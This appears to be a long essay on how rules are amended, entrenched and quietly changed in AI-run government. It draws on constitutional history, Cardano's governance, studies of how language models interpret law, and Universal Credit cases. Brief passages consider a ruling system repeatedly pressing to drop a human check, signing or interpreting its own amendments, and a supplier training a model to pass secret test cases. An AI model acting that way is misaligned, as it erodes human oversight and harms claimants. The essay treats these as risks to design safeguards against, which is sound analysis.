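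A formal amendment usually has four steps. Someone proposes a new text, someone approves it, a waiting period gives others time to object, and someone puts the text into effect. In a government run by people, the last step is almost a formality, because officials read the new statute and follow it. In an automated scheme, a technician has to install a new version of the program. If the technician installs it before parliament votes, or never installs it, the vote doesn't change how the program treats people's claims.

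A system that proposes rule changes can weaken human oversight, even though proposing looks like the safest step to hand to a machine. The UAE's planned digital twin would make such proposals. A system told to pay benefits quickly could reasonably recommend dropping the caseworker check, since its figures would show that the check adds days and seldom changes the result. If parliament refuses, the system can easily make the same recommendation next month with new figures. Opponents have to defeat the proposal every time, because parliament only has to accept it once for the check to be dropped.

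### How 51 votes can do the work of 67

Legislatures often protect important rules by requiring more than a simple majority to change them. Suppose a 100-seat assembly needs 67 votes to repeal the caseworker check, and the government has 51 seats. The government cannot repeal the check directly, but the clause that sets the 67-vote threshold is an ordinary one, which 51 votes can amend. The government could therefore lower the threshold to 51 and then repeal the check on the same afternoon, without breaking any rules.

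Let *s* be the number of votes it takes to repeal the safeguard, and *a* the number it takes to amend the clause that sets *s*. A determined majority needs only the smaller of the two, so the safeguard's real protection is

*p* = min(*s*, *a*)

With *s* = 67 and *a* = 51, *p* is 51, and raising *s* to 90 would not change it. Adding a third clause that requires 67 votes to amend the second would not help much, because the government would then amend the third one first. The chain has to end either in a clause that covers its own amendment or in something the assembly cannot change.

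This happened several times in colonial Australia. The first constitution of New South Wales required special majorities for certain changes. One of these rules, recited in NSW Parliament's *Constitution Act Amendment Act* of 1857, required two-thirds of the members of the lower house to vote for any bill to redistribute seats. Parliament repealed the special majorities that year. Berriedale Keith, a scholar of the British Empire's constitutions, records in *Responsible government in the Dominions* that some opponents called the repeal illegal because the two-thirds clause could itself be changed only by a two-thirds vote, but their objection failed.

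Some Queensland legislators did not know about the gap. In 1871 a member told the Queensland Parliament that they had all believed any alteration of the Constitution Act needed a two-thirds majority in both houses, and that they had apparently been wrong. An ordinary act removed one of the special requirements that year, according to *Responsible government in the Dominions*. A two-thirds rule protecting the upper house survived until 1908, when parliament repealed it, because nobody had thought to protect the rule itself from repeal. Justice Starke recounted that episode in the High Court of Australia's *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan* (1931), a case about a parliament that had closed the gap.

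### A clause that protects itself

In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales added section 7A to the state's constitution to protect its upper house, the Legislative Council. A bill to abolish the Council had to pass both houses and then, at least two months later, win a majority of voters in a referendum before it could be presented for royal assent, the last step in making it law. Subsection 6 applied the same procedure to any bill to repeal or amend section 7A, which makes *a* equal to *s* in the notation above.

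A new government wanted to abolish the Council. By December 1930 both houses had passed a bill to do so and another to repeal section 7A, and ministers meant to present both for assent without a referendum. The Council had itself introduced and passed both bills, apparently because it trusted the referendum requirement to stop them from becoming law. Two of its members sued and won an injunction in the state's Supreme Court, and the High Court of Australia upheld it by three judges to two.

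The final appeal went to the Privy Council, a committee of judges in London that then had the last word on Australian cases. The government's lawyers argued that no parliament can bind its successors. The Privy Council rejected this argument in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932), relying on a British statute, the *Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865*. The Act gave colonial legislatures full power to make laws about their own constitution, powers and procedure, provided they passed them in "such manner and form" as the law in force required. A referendum counted as manner and form, so the bills could not become law without a referendum, and even presenting them for assent without one would have been unlawful.

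Chief Justice Gavan Duffy, dissenting in the High Court, thought that whoever imposed the referendum requirement could also remove it. His point has some force, because the parliament of 1929 had adopted section 7A without a referendum but denied later parliaments the freedom to repeal it the same way. Justice Rich replied that a parliament with power over its own constitution may choose to protect it against "improvident or hasty action".

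The wording of subsection 6 would have achieved little on its own. Starke accepted that the British Parliament could free itself from any such restriction at any time, because no higher law bound it. New South Wales was different because a higher statute, which its parliament could not repeal, required it to follow its own procedures. The special majorities of the 1850s lacked this support, since the British act behind them preserved them only "until and unless the said conditions shall be repealed or altered" by the local legislature. A court was also willing to act against the 1930 bills before they took effect. A self-protecting clause in the law of an AI-run government would likewise need a body outside the system that refuses to recognise an amendment made the wrong way.

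The legal protection is also narrower than the case might suggest. According to the Proportional Representation Society of Australia, a campaign group, Australian courts enforce such requirements on a state parliament only when the new law concerns that parliament's own constitution, powers or procedure. A state law requiring a referendum to repeal the caseworker check would probably be unenforceable, because the check concerns benefits. Section 7A also left voters able to change or abolish the Council. They narrowly approved a reform in 1933 and rejected abolition in 1961 by 58 percent to 42.

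### Ross's puzzle

Self-protecting clauses raise a logical problem that the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross studied. Section 88 of Denmark's constitution sets the procedure for amending the constitution. Suppose people use that procedure, *P*, to replace section 88 with a clause that allows amendment only by an easier procedure, *Q*. The new clause is valid only because section 88 authorised it. But section 88 allows amendment only by *P*, so if the change is an inference from the old rule to the new one, its conclusion contradicts its premise. Ross also doubted that a law has any meaning insofar as it refers to itself.

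H. L. A. Hart, whose distinction between primary and secondary rules explains why amendment rules matter, replied in "Self-Referring Laws" (1964). He argued that a clause covering every section of a constitution, including itself, is not empty, because it also refers to the other sections. He added that *P* and *Q* do not contradict each other if they apply at different times, with *P* in force until the change and *Q* afterwards. Ross was not persuaded. In 1969 he argued that a valid change of section 88 must rest on an unwritten rule, roughly that people should obey the authority set up by section 88 until it names a successor, and then obey the successor. The drawback of this solution is that no procedure can amend the unwritten rule.

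The American philosopher Peter Suber took Ross's logic seriously in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) but denied that it settles what is lawful. Legal systems do change their amendment clauses, and officials and citizens accept the results. He argued that this acceptance makes the new clause law, whether or not anyone can deduce it from the old one. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players take turns proposing changes to the rules. Some of the starting rules are called "immutable", but the players can turn them into ordinary rules by unanimous vote and then change them like any others. If the rules become so tangled that play cannot continue, the first player unable to complete a turn wins.

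Hart's answer seems good enough for most purposes, since people routinely follow an instruction until another one replaces it. Suber's emphasis on acceptance matters more when a machine applies the rules. Judges can refuse to treat a suspicious new amendment clause as law, as the Australian courts did with the two bills. A program that has replaced its own amendment rule runs the replacement, and people's acceptance plays no part unless someone has arranged a point at which they can refuse it.

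### Amendments beyond any majority's power

Some courts hold that certain constitutional changes are invalid even when made by the correct procedure. The leading case is *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala* (1973), in which India's Supreme Court ruled by seven judges to six that parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". In 1976 parliament tried to remove this limit by amending the amendment clause to declare its power unlimited and bar courts from reviewing amendments. The court struck down those changes in 1980, reasoning that the limit on parliament's amending power was itself part of the basic structure and that parliament could not use that power to remove the limit.

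The Indian constitution doesn't list what is basic, so judges decide case by case. This is the main objection to the doctrine, and it grew stronger in 2015, when the court used the doctrine to strike down an amendment that would have reduced judges' role in choosing new judges. Germany avoids part of this problem with a written list. Article 79(3) of its constitution forbids amendments that affect human dignity or the basic principles of the democratic and federal state. But the list doesn't include Article 79(3) itself, so lawyers have had to ask whether a majority could repeal that article first and the principles afterwards. Most German scholars say it could not.

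For a ruling system, a short written list of permanent limits would be safer than a general doctrine. The written list might include people's power to switch the system off, independent appeals and the publication of every rule. Without a list, such a doctrine gives enormous power to whoever interprets it. If the ruling system also interpreted the constitution, it would decide which limits on itself were permanent.

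### Whoever can replace the program

So far the final obstacle has been a court. In software, whoever can install code has final control over the rules. The caseworker check may be a few lines of code that look for a recorded approval before the program stops a payment. A law requiring 67 votes doesn't prevent a technician with administrator access from deleting those lines.

A common defence is to have the computer accept a new version only if several people, for example three of five key-holders, have approved it with their digital signatures. The list of key-holders is then part of the amendment rule. If a single administrator can edit that list, changing the system takes only one person, or min(3, 1), just as it took only 51 votes in the assembly. Requiring several signatures also adds little protection if all five key-holders report to the same minister and may do as the minister asks.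 The ruling system should not have access to any of the keys, because it might sign for its own amendments.

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes putting a separate checking program between AI agents and the building equipment they control. These agents run the heating or negotiate energy use for tenants and owners. The checker would enforce two tiers of rules, an upper tier that is hard to amend and a lower one that people can revise easily, and would block any command that broke them. Ghoroghi treats the difficulty of amending each tier as a design choice, and observes that existing frameworks for governing software agents can represent such tiers but include no theory of which rules belong in which. The proposal is a research agenda, and Ghoroghi grants that the checker can be wrong and needs governing too. Somebody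 must be able to update it, and that person's powers matter at least as much as the rules in the upper tier.

### Cardano's self-amending rules

Cardano, a blockchain that keeps accounts in a currency called ADA, is one of the larger working examples of software that amends its own rules. It applies changes to its rules and pays out public money without an official carrying out each decision, though it is not an AI system. Talmon and Elem (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*. Their account is fairly critical, although one of them works for the company that built much of Cardano.

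Anyone who deposits 100,000 ADA, about $16,000 in July 2026, can propose a change. Three bodies vote: representatives chosen by ADA holders, the operators who run the network's computers, and a constitutional committee whose members have one vote each. The type of change determines which of them must agree.

| Change | Representatives | Operators | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| New constitution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
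| Incompatible new version of the software | Yes | Yes, and they must install it | Yes |
| Voting thresholds and similar settings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Payment from the common treasury | Yes | No | Yes |
| Removal or replacement of the committee | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee has no vote on its own removal, which stops it from entrenching itself. The rules for voting thresholds are weaker. Operators can block a new constitution, but they have no vote on the setting that determines what share of their votes it requires. The representatives and the committee could therefore lower the operators' threshold first and then change the constitution, much as Queensland's parliament did in 1908. Automatic checks reject settings outside the limits fixed by the constitution, and replacing those checks requires the operators' consent, so the gap is probably narrower in practice than it appears from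 the voting rules alone.

New software versions have a further protection because one group approves them and another installs them. If too few operators install an approved version, the network stays on the old one. An upgrade in September 2024 required operators with 70 percent of the stake to be ready, and one in January 2025 required 85 percent. This step lets people refuse a change, but it also lets a minority of operators block a needed repair indefinitely. Treasury payments and changes to settings take effect automatically, without this step.

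A proposal can also meet a high threshold with a small share of all possible votes. In March 2026, holders of only about 15.7 percent of the ADA in circulation had actively delegated their votes. A proposal that needs 67 percent of the active vote can therefore pass with about 10.5 percent of the ADA in circulation (0.67 × 15.7). The ten largest representatives controlled nearly half of the active vote, and Talmon and Elem found that 94 percent of the people who had chosen a representative did not switch in the following eleven months, even though switching is practically free. A parliament in which most members never turn up would have a similar problem, and raising the threshold from 67 to 75 percent would not fix it.

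### Delays and expiry dates

A waiting period works only if it falls at the right point in the procedure. Beanstalk, a financial project whose currency holders voted on changes to its code, lost its funds in April 2022 because its waiting period came before approval. In a single transaction, an attacker borrowed a very large sum, converted it into more than two-thirds of the votes, approved a proposal that handed over the project's money, and repaid the loan. The proposal had been public for about a day, but it had no visible support until it passed, and it took effect immediately. A wait between approval and effect would have given others a chance to respond.

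Cardano deals with this by weighting votes by what people held at the start of a five-day period, so money borrowed for a few seconds would not count. Approved changes also take effect only when the next period begins. Five days may be enough for experts who watch the network for a living, but section 7A's two months are more realistic for a public that has to hear about a change, understand it and organise against it. Even two months would help little if a system produced 400 proposals a month, because few people would find the one that mattered.

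Delaying a rule change prolongs any harm the existing rule is doing. If a faulty update stops the wrong people's benefits, nobody should have to wait two months to fix it. The usual solution is to let an official suspend the update immediately but require the full procedure for adopting a new rule. This works if the agency still has enough staff to decide cases while the update is suspended.

An expiry date can apply to a proposal or to a power. Cardano's proposals lapse if they aren't approved within a set time, by default six periods, or about a month. This prevents someone from reviving an old proposal when opponents have stopped paying attention. If the benefit system's authority to decide cases ended every three years, its supporters would have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to end it. But renewal may become routine once the agency has dismissed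 the people who could do the work instead. The caseworker check should have no expiry date, because if it had one, its opponents would only have to wait for it to lapse.

### When the old text returns but the old behaviour does not

Restoring the old text roughly undoes a bad change to an ordinary program, but it may not undo a bad amendment to the rules of an AI system that keeps a memory of its past work. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this on an assistant built with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated language model. The assistant began with a written description of itself that stressed care and uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, then gave the assistant exchanges in which users rewarded speed and confidence. The assistant chose which exchanges to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories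 in place.

A second model scored the assistant's answers to five workplace problems, such as how to handle a suspicious payment, for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The average was 2.0 with the original description, 7.0 with the edited description and memories, and 5.4 after the original description returned. The share of the change that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

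or about two-thirds. Anyone who inspected only the description would have concluded that the assistant was back to normal.

Five problems and one judging model are a thin basis for a general claim. A follow-up used ten problems and two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and measured how far the answers moved from the originals in wording and meaning. Most of the difference again remained after the old description was restored, but this result is less clear than it first appears. The memory in the follow-up consisted of 50 general technical questions and answers unrelated to being decisive, and Tallam concedes that adding almost any material might have changed the answers as much. The follow-up also did not test restoring the description and clearing the memory together.

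Such a condition would have been partly a formality, as Tallam points out, because a model given the original description and an empty memory receives the same input as before. A government can therefore restore old behaviour if it has kept a copy of everything that shaped it, including the stored memory and the model's internal settings if those have changed too. Suppose the agency repeals its guidance on early wages after six months. It should also remove the case notes that the system made under that guidance, then rerun a fixed set of test cases to see whether the December claimant keeps her benefit. The longer it waits, the more of the system's later work will depend on those notes. Restoring the old behaviour also does not repay the claimants who lost money in the meantime.

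### The cost of entrenchment

Entrenchment protects bad rules as well as good ones. Hansard records a version of this objection from 1855, when a speaker in the British House of Commons asked why a colony should need a two-thirds majority to alter its constitution if a simple majority was good enough for other laws. The history of New South Wales supports him to some extent. Hamilton, in *New South Wales*, explains that the conservative politician William Wentworth secured both the two-thirds rule on redistributing seats and an arrangement that gave extra weight to conservative country areas. The repeal of 1857 removed an obstacle to fairer representation, although it looks like a trick if one considers only the procedure.

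The risk is greater with a new technology, because the people who write the first safeguards know little about how the system will fail. They might entrench a requirement that a caseworker read the system's written explanation, and discover a few years later that the explanations do not reflect how the system reaches its decisions. Repealing the requirement would then take 67 votes.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark propose making AI constitutions easier to revise. These are written statements of values that developers use to train a model. The researchers worry that a text fixed at training time will stop matching the society it is meant to represent, but accept that a text which changes too freely no longer constrains anything. They would keep commitments grounded in human rights and democratic values relatively fixed,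 and open the rest to repeated public revision. Every change would be visible, and every provision would carry a record of its source.

They would also mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would keep the minority's wording beside the majority's, so that later reviewers could see who had lost and whether the same group kept losing. An underdetermined provision would deliberately leave a question open until someone has to apply the text. That is reasonable for a chatbot that works under several countries' laws, but it would be risky in a benefit system, because the system would fill the gap itself, possibly to the claimant's disadvantage. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes public services a model should often refer contested questions to a person, and it ought to do the same with questions left open.

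Their evidence that public revision can resist manipulation comes from a computer simulation. In it, the process held up even if half of the participating citizens acted in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned people held 75 percent of the seats on the decision-making body. Assuming this leaves out much of the problem, since anyone who wanted to capture the process would try to win those seats. They treat the question of who should have authority to put an approved change into effect as an unsolved design problem, but for a ruling system it is probably the most important one.

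One compromise is to entrench only a few rules, mainly procedural ones. The 1,500 limit should be easy to change, because prices rise and parliaments make mistakes. The rules on who can install new code, who hears appeals and who can suspend the system should be much harder to weaken. Parliament can also require 51 votes to take a power away from the system but 67 to give it a new one. This makes it easier to correct too much trust in the system than too much caution, but it also lets a narrow majority shut down a system that many people rely on for their income.

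## Changing what a rule does while its text stays the same

A 67-vote rule protects a law's wording much more than its effect. Officials, programmers and machines all handle the law before a claimant is paid, and each has to settle points that the wording leaves open. Any of these choices can change who gets paid, without a vote and often without anyone noticing.

### From statute to decision

In the benefit example, officials write guidance on how to work out whether a claimant's income in a month exceeds 1,500. Programmers turn the guidance into code, or into a *prompt*, the written instructions that a language model receives with each case. The program or model then applies those instructions to one person's data.

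Suppose an employer pays a claimant 1,300 every four weeks. Thirteen payments fall in 12 months, so one month contains two. If income counts on the day it arrives, her income that month is 2,600 and her benefit stops. If the system spreads her pay over the year, her income is 1,300 × 13 / 12, or about 1,408 a month, and her benefit continues. The system could also multiply her daily pay by the number of days in the month, which would never give more than 1,440.

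Spreading is much harsher for a claimant who gets 1,400 every four weeks, even though it looks more lenient. Her monthly average is about 1,517, so she would lose her benefit all year.

| How the system counts four-weekly pay | Months without benefit, paid 1,300 | Months without benefit, paid 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| On the day it arrives | 1 | 1 |
| Annual pay divided by 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Daily pay times days in the month | 0 | 7 |

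The statute is consistent with all of these methods. Suppose the guidance tells staff to spread regular wages over the year, but the payroll data contain only payment dates. A programmer who adds up payments by date overrides the guidance, perhaps without reading it. If a language model decides the cases, someone might shorten the prompt to save money and cut the sentence about four-weekly pay, leaving the model to pick a method.

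### An early wage in the British benefit system

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, passes through the same stages. A 2012 act left the definition of income to regulations. These base it on the "actual amounts received" in each monthly assessment period, counted from the date of the claim. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the reports to the Department for Work and Pensions. A computer then calculates the award.

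Danielle Johnson, who served dinners at a school, earned £472 a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of each month, and her benefit assessment period began on the last day. When that day fell on a weekend, her wages came early, so one period included two payments and the next included none. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) gives sample periods in which she received £849.92 in benefit when the computer counted one wage, £386.80 when it counted two, and £916.08 when it counted none.

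These swings did not cancel out over the year. The scheme deducts 63 percent of whatever a parent like Johnson earns above a monthly work allowance, which was £192 in 2018. Over two ordinary months the deduction is

2 × 0.63 × (472 − 192) = £352.80

If both wages fall in the same month, it is

0.63 × (944 − 192) = £473.76

Each early payment therefore cost her about £121. Rose, who wrote the main judgment, counted four lost allowances in 2018 for a claimant with Johnson's dates. Those come to £484, close to the £500 a year Johnson told the court she was losing.

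Nobody seems to have chosen this result. Rose found no record that officials had raised the problem with the minister when they designed the scheme. A claimant's benefit could depend on which pay date the employer reported. The tax authority had instructed employers to report the usual date even when they paid early, and some of those affected would have avoided the problem if their employers had done so.

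Johnson and three other single mothers went to court, and in 2019 the Divisional Court ruled that the department had misread its own regulation. Under the regulation, income is "to be based on" the amounts received, and the judges thought this wording allowed a wage to be counted in the month it was for. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading in June 2020. Rose pointed out that many people live on commission or lump sums, which are hard to assign to one month. She also relied on one of the scheme's aims, which was to let a computer calculate awards without an official judging each payment. That is a fair argument, but it means that the software's requirements helped determine what the law meant.

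The claimants still won, because the court held that leaving the problem unsolved was irrational. A senior official had said that rebuilding the calculator would cost many hundreds of millions of pounds or more, and another witness said that each manual correction would take an hour and a half of staff time. Rose did not believe that the program was so hard to change. She observed that the department had already amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer".

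The amendment that followed lets the department move a monthly wage from one assessment period to another. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), the Department for Work and Pensions predicted no significant impact on the public sector, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence about cost. The new rule took effect on 16 November, according to the department's *Memo ADM 27/20* (2020), guidance for the officials who apply it.

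The judgment did not by itself change what the computer did. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, a judge set aside four decisions about one claimant as unlawful, two of which were made after the earlier judgment. The department also had trouble finding the people it had underpaid. A minister said in Hansard's *Universal Credit* (2020) that the department knew of about 1,000 claimants who had disputed their earnings, whereas the court thought the problem might affect 85,000.

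The amendment covers only monthly pay. Sharon Pantellerisco, a carer, was paid every four weeks, like the claimant on 1,300. Universal Credit caps a household's total benefits, but lifts the cap for anyone whose earnings in a calendar month match 16 hours a week at the minimum wage, then about £569. Pantellerisco worked exactly 16 hours a week at that wage, but four weeks' pay came to only about £525. The Court of Appeal's *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021) records that she missed the threshold in eleven months out of twelve and lost about £490 each time. The High Court had called this irrational too, but the government won on appeal, according to Hall's *UC*, written for the Child Poverty Action Group, whose lawyers had brought the case.

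### Wrongly coded rules in Colorado and Arkansas

In the British case the computer did what the regulations required, as the Court of Appeal interpreted them. A program can also apply a rule that no regulation contains. The American legal scholar Danielle Citron gave an early account of this in *Technological Due Process* (2008), arguing that programmers inevitably alter rules when they write them into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the alterations. She added that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right, so an appeal may not expose the mistake.

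One of her main examples was Colorado's benefits system, which counties use to decide who gets food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2008 the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million for errors in processing food aid, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). That sum does not show how many of the errors came from wrongly coded rules, because the system also made it easy for staff to make mistakes. A moderately complex application could take 80 screens, and workers copied data between them by hand.

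Colorado still uses the system. *Reform the CBMS* (2025), an advocacy group's briefing, reports that many people lost their insurance when the state resumed regular checks on Medicaid eligibility after the pandemic. It says this happened because the system did not register documents they had sent and did not keep them enrolled while county staff finished the work. The briefing also cites a 2023 audit, which found that more than 85 percent of people refused benefits for missing information had never been told by the state what information it wanted.

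In 2016 Arkansas hired a software company to build an algorithm that would assess how much home care disabled people need. *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that the algorithm cut the hours of a patient whose foot had been amputated, on the grounds that the patient had no "foot problems". An assessor who visited the patient would be unlikely to have made that mistake. The article says the program harmed nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients, but this is probably an overstatement, since most people on Medicaid do not receive home care. It may mean nearly half of those who do.

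### How steadily language models interpret law

A language model's reading of a rule can change with the wording of the question, whereas a wrongly coded rule at least stays the same until someone edits the code, so an investigator can find it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this with 138 invented insurance disputes based on real policies. In one, a minor accident damages the satellite navigation system in a man's car, and the model has to decide whether the system counts as one of the car "accessories" his policy covers. The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policy applied.

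Testing 15 models on 138 disputes gave 2,070 pairs. In 2,061 of them, the model's answer changed with the wording. The figure overstates the problem somewhat, because a few questions contained double negatives that would confuse people too, and most of the models were small. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were unanimous in only a third of cases. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer to all nine wordings in 5 disputes and to eight of the nine in another 63.

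The results also depended on the model. With the plainest wording, GPT-4 found for the policyholder in 77 of the 138 disputes, a large version of Meta's Llama in 59, and a small model from Google in 131. In an earlier survey, a majority of respondents had sided with the policyholder in 84 of the disputes. The models could also disagree with the public about a particular case. When a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through her floor, GPT-4 was confident that her cover for a "flow of water from an internal source" applied, but only 17 percent of the people surveyed agreed.

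Even repeating the same question can produce a different answer. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 hard questions from real cases and asked leading models of the time which side should win. When asked the same question again, the models sometimes picked the other side, even though the researchers had set randomness to its minimum.

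All these models are now old, and newer ones seem less sensitive to wording. In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Petersen and others found that GPT-5's answers were fairly consistent across wordings when it reasoned before answering, though they still did not match human judgements well. So it would be wrong to assume that a system bought today would change its answers with the wording as often as GPT-4 did.

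A more consistent model would solve only part of the problem. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), Judge Newsom, who has asked AI what statutory words mean, implicitly assumes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Better models make the second assumption safer, but not the first. The statute does not settle whether four-weekly pay should count when it arrives or be spread over the year, so a model cannot find the answer by reading the text more skilfully. Always spreading the pay is a policy choice, and a model's consistency may make that choice harder to notice.

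### When the supplier updates the model

Many agencies will interpret their rules with a model that a supplier owns and runs on its own computers. Suppliers regularly retrain and replace their models to make them faster, cheaper, safer or better at writing code. If the new model interprets "income" differently, the law has changed for everyone whose case depends on that word, even though parliament has not voted and the agency has not changed its guidance or its prompt.

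If one decision in 200 depends on how the model treats four-weekly pay, a system that makes 20,000 decisions a day would decide 100 of them differently, starting on the morning of the update. Each claimant would get a letter that gave a reason. Nobody at the agency would have particular cause to compare those letters with last month's, and the supplier's staff may never have heard of the benefit.

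Purushothama and colleagues have some evidence that training can shift a model's readings this much. A small Llama model found for the policyholder in 80 of the 138 disputes before *instruction tuning*, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, and in none afterwards. The same kind of training made Google's small model far more likely to find for the policyholder, so the direction of the change was hard to predict. An ordinary update should have a smaller effect, because an agency would not normally replace an untuned model with a tuned one. Still, general training in following instructions changed how both models read insurance contracts.

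This weakens the protections on installing new code. An agency may require three of its five key-holders to sign before its program can change. But if the program gets its answers from a supplier's model, the supplier can change the results without any of the keys.

Legislators might sometimes want a rule that changes by itself. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, imagine a pollution standard enacted as a learning algorithm, which would adjust its targets as factories changed their behaviour. A legislature that meets only occasionally could keep a law up to date this way. Cuéllar and Huq accept that people would still make the important judgements, but earlier, when engineers design the tool, and largely out of sight of those the law binds. The legislature would at least have agreed to the updating, whereas no legislature has agreed to a supplier's routine update.

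### Publishing the rule as code

Some reformers want governments to publish an official version of each rule that computers can run, an approach called *rules as code*. The main advantage is that code has to be explicit. A program for the benefit scheme must either add up payments by date or do something else, so whoever approves it has to address the question the statute left open. Cuéllar and Huq make a similar point about learning algorithms, since someone has to state the goal precisely before they can be trained. Claimants' advisers could also run their own cases through the official program to see how it treats an early wage.

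Legislators probably wouldn't learn much from the code, since most of them can't read it. A page of worked examples, including the claimants on 1,300 and 1,400, would help them more. The law must also specify which version prevails if the text and the code conflict. If the code prevails, every programming mistake becomes law. It seems safer to let the text prevail and treat the code as one more interpretation that a court can correct, though the *Johnson* case suggests that judges may read the text to suit the software.

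The approach works better for thresholds and dates than for words such as "reasonable" or "good cause". To code those words, programmers have to replace a judgement with a fixed test, much as happened with the Arkansas patient's feet.

A more modest approach appears in 2026 legislation from the Colorado General Assembly, which calls for replacing the state's benefits technology with separate modules built on published, open standards, and for having the state make strategy and product decisions. That should make it easier to change suppliers, but it does not by itself ensure that the rules inside the modules match the statute.

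### Fixed versions and a bank of decided cases

The simplest protection against a supplier's update is to refuse it. An agency can specify a fixed version of the model in its contract or, for more security, run a model on its own machines. This gives it time to test a replacement, but it cannot refuse updates forever, because suppliers withdraw old models. Refusing updates also leaves the old model's mistakes in place. A fixed model can also give different answers to the same question, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found when they repeated their questions.

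So the agency also needs a way to see what an update would change. It could keep a bank of cases that people have decided carefully and run them through the new version before installing it. If the update would change a share *q* of all decisions, and the bank holds *N* cases drawn at random, the chance that none of them reveals the change is

(1 − *q*)^*N*

If a change affects one case in 200, a bank of 100 cases has about a 61 percent chance of missing it. The agency would need about 600 cases to cut that chance to 5 percent.

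Random sampling is a poor way to find rare problems. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that double monthly wages affected less than 1 percent of working claimants, so a random sample of 100 could easily include none of them. The bank of test cases should therefore include unusual cases on purpose, such as early wages, four-weekly pay and every situation that has led to a successful appeal. The agency should also word each case several ways and run each wording repeatedly, or it will mistake normal variation in the model's answers for an effect of the update. It should keep some cases secret, because a supplier that knew them all could train its model to pass.

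More fundamentally, the bank can only show whether the new version agrees with past decisions. If the British department had assembled a bank in 2019, it would have recorded Johnson's double wages as correct, and an update that fixed the problem would have failed the test. People have to review the expected answers whenever a court or parliament changes the law, and someone other than the supplier has to investigate each difference. Citron proposed something similar for coded rules, an *inquisitorial* form of quality control in which officials look for errors themselves. It would replace part of the work that claimants and their lawyers do in a hearing.

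### Treating a new reading as an amendment

Testing an update achieves little if the agency is allowed to install it whatever the result. The strongest remedy would be to count a change in how the system interprets a rule as a change to the rule itself. If the new version treated a whole class of claimants differently, the agency would have to publish the difference, allow time for objections and get approval from whoever has the authority to amend the guidance or regulation.

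American law already offers some support for this. Agencies must usually consult the public before they adopt a rule, and the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) argues that an agency can break that requirement by adopting an algorithm to decide benefits. The same argument could naturally extend to an update that changes the results, although an agency could reply that it had only replaced a tool.

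The hard part is deciding how large a change must be to require public consultation. If one altered decision in the test bank were enough, the agency would have to consult every time the model's output varied, and it might stop fixing errors to avoid this. A threshold of 1 percent of claimants might have missed the fault in Universal Credit. It might be better to consider whether the changed cases have something in common, such as four-weekly pay, than how many there are. Corrections in claimants' favour could take effect at once and go through the procedure afterwards.

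Courts also change how a rule is interpreted without amending its text, and few people think parliament should vote on every judgment. But a court publishes its reasons, hears both sides and can be overruled, as the Divisional Court was in 2020. A supplier's update to an AI system has none of these safeguards unless the law requires them.

### Human officials drift too

People also change what rules do. Caseworkers develop habits, new managers bring new priorities, and two courts read the same sentence about "actual amounts received" in opposite ways within 18 months. Purushothama and colleagues discuss a study by Martínez, who found that GPT-4 agreed with most ordinary people on 78 percent of questions from decided American cases. He concluded that, under controlled conditions, models can follow public understanding at least as well as the courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that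 judges should be wary of a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time, but the comparison with the courts is fair. An AI system that governs could apply rules somewhat inconsistently and still be more consistent than a large welfare office.

The greater difference is in scale. A caseworker's mistake harms the people on her list, whereas an update reaches every case in the country on the same day. It also removes the comparisons that people use to discover mistakes. Claire Woods, one of Johnson's fellow claimants, had a sister on the same benefit whose assessment period started mid-month and who never had the problem. If every claimant in the same position gets the same wrong answer, none of them can point to another who got the right one.

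Human drift is also easier to see from inside an office, because people usually have to tell one another about it. A manager who wants staff to read a rule more strictly sends a memo or holds a training day, and someone may object or keep a copy. A model's reading can shift without any such message. But a shift in a model is easier to test, because an agency that has kept the old version can run both versions on the same 600 cases in an afternoon. If it gave those cases to a thousand caseworkers before and after a training day, it couldn't expect them to have forgotten the first round.

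## Hiding the rule that is in force

An agency can compare two versions of a model if it has kept both, but a claimant usually has only a letter. Suppose a claimant with an income of 1,470 loses her benefit because of the hidden margin of 50. She reads in her letter that she is over the limit, then looks up the limit and finds that it is 1,500. She will probably conclude that the agency has her income wrong, and she may spend months trying to correct a record that is right.

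When Lon Fuller warned against secret rules, he could assume that such a rule was written down somewhere or that some official could state it. In an AI system that governs, a secret rule may be in several places, some of them much harder to search than paper files.

| Where the operative rule is | Who could find it | How |
|---|---|---|
| An internal policy that the agency never published | Staff, courts, journalists | A leak, a records request or a lawsuit |
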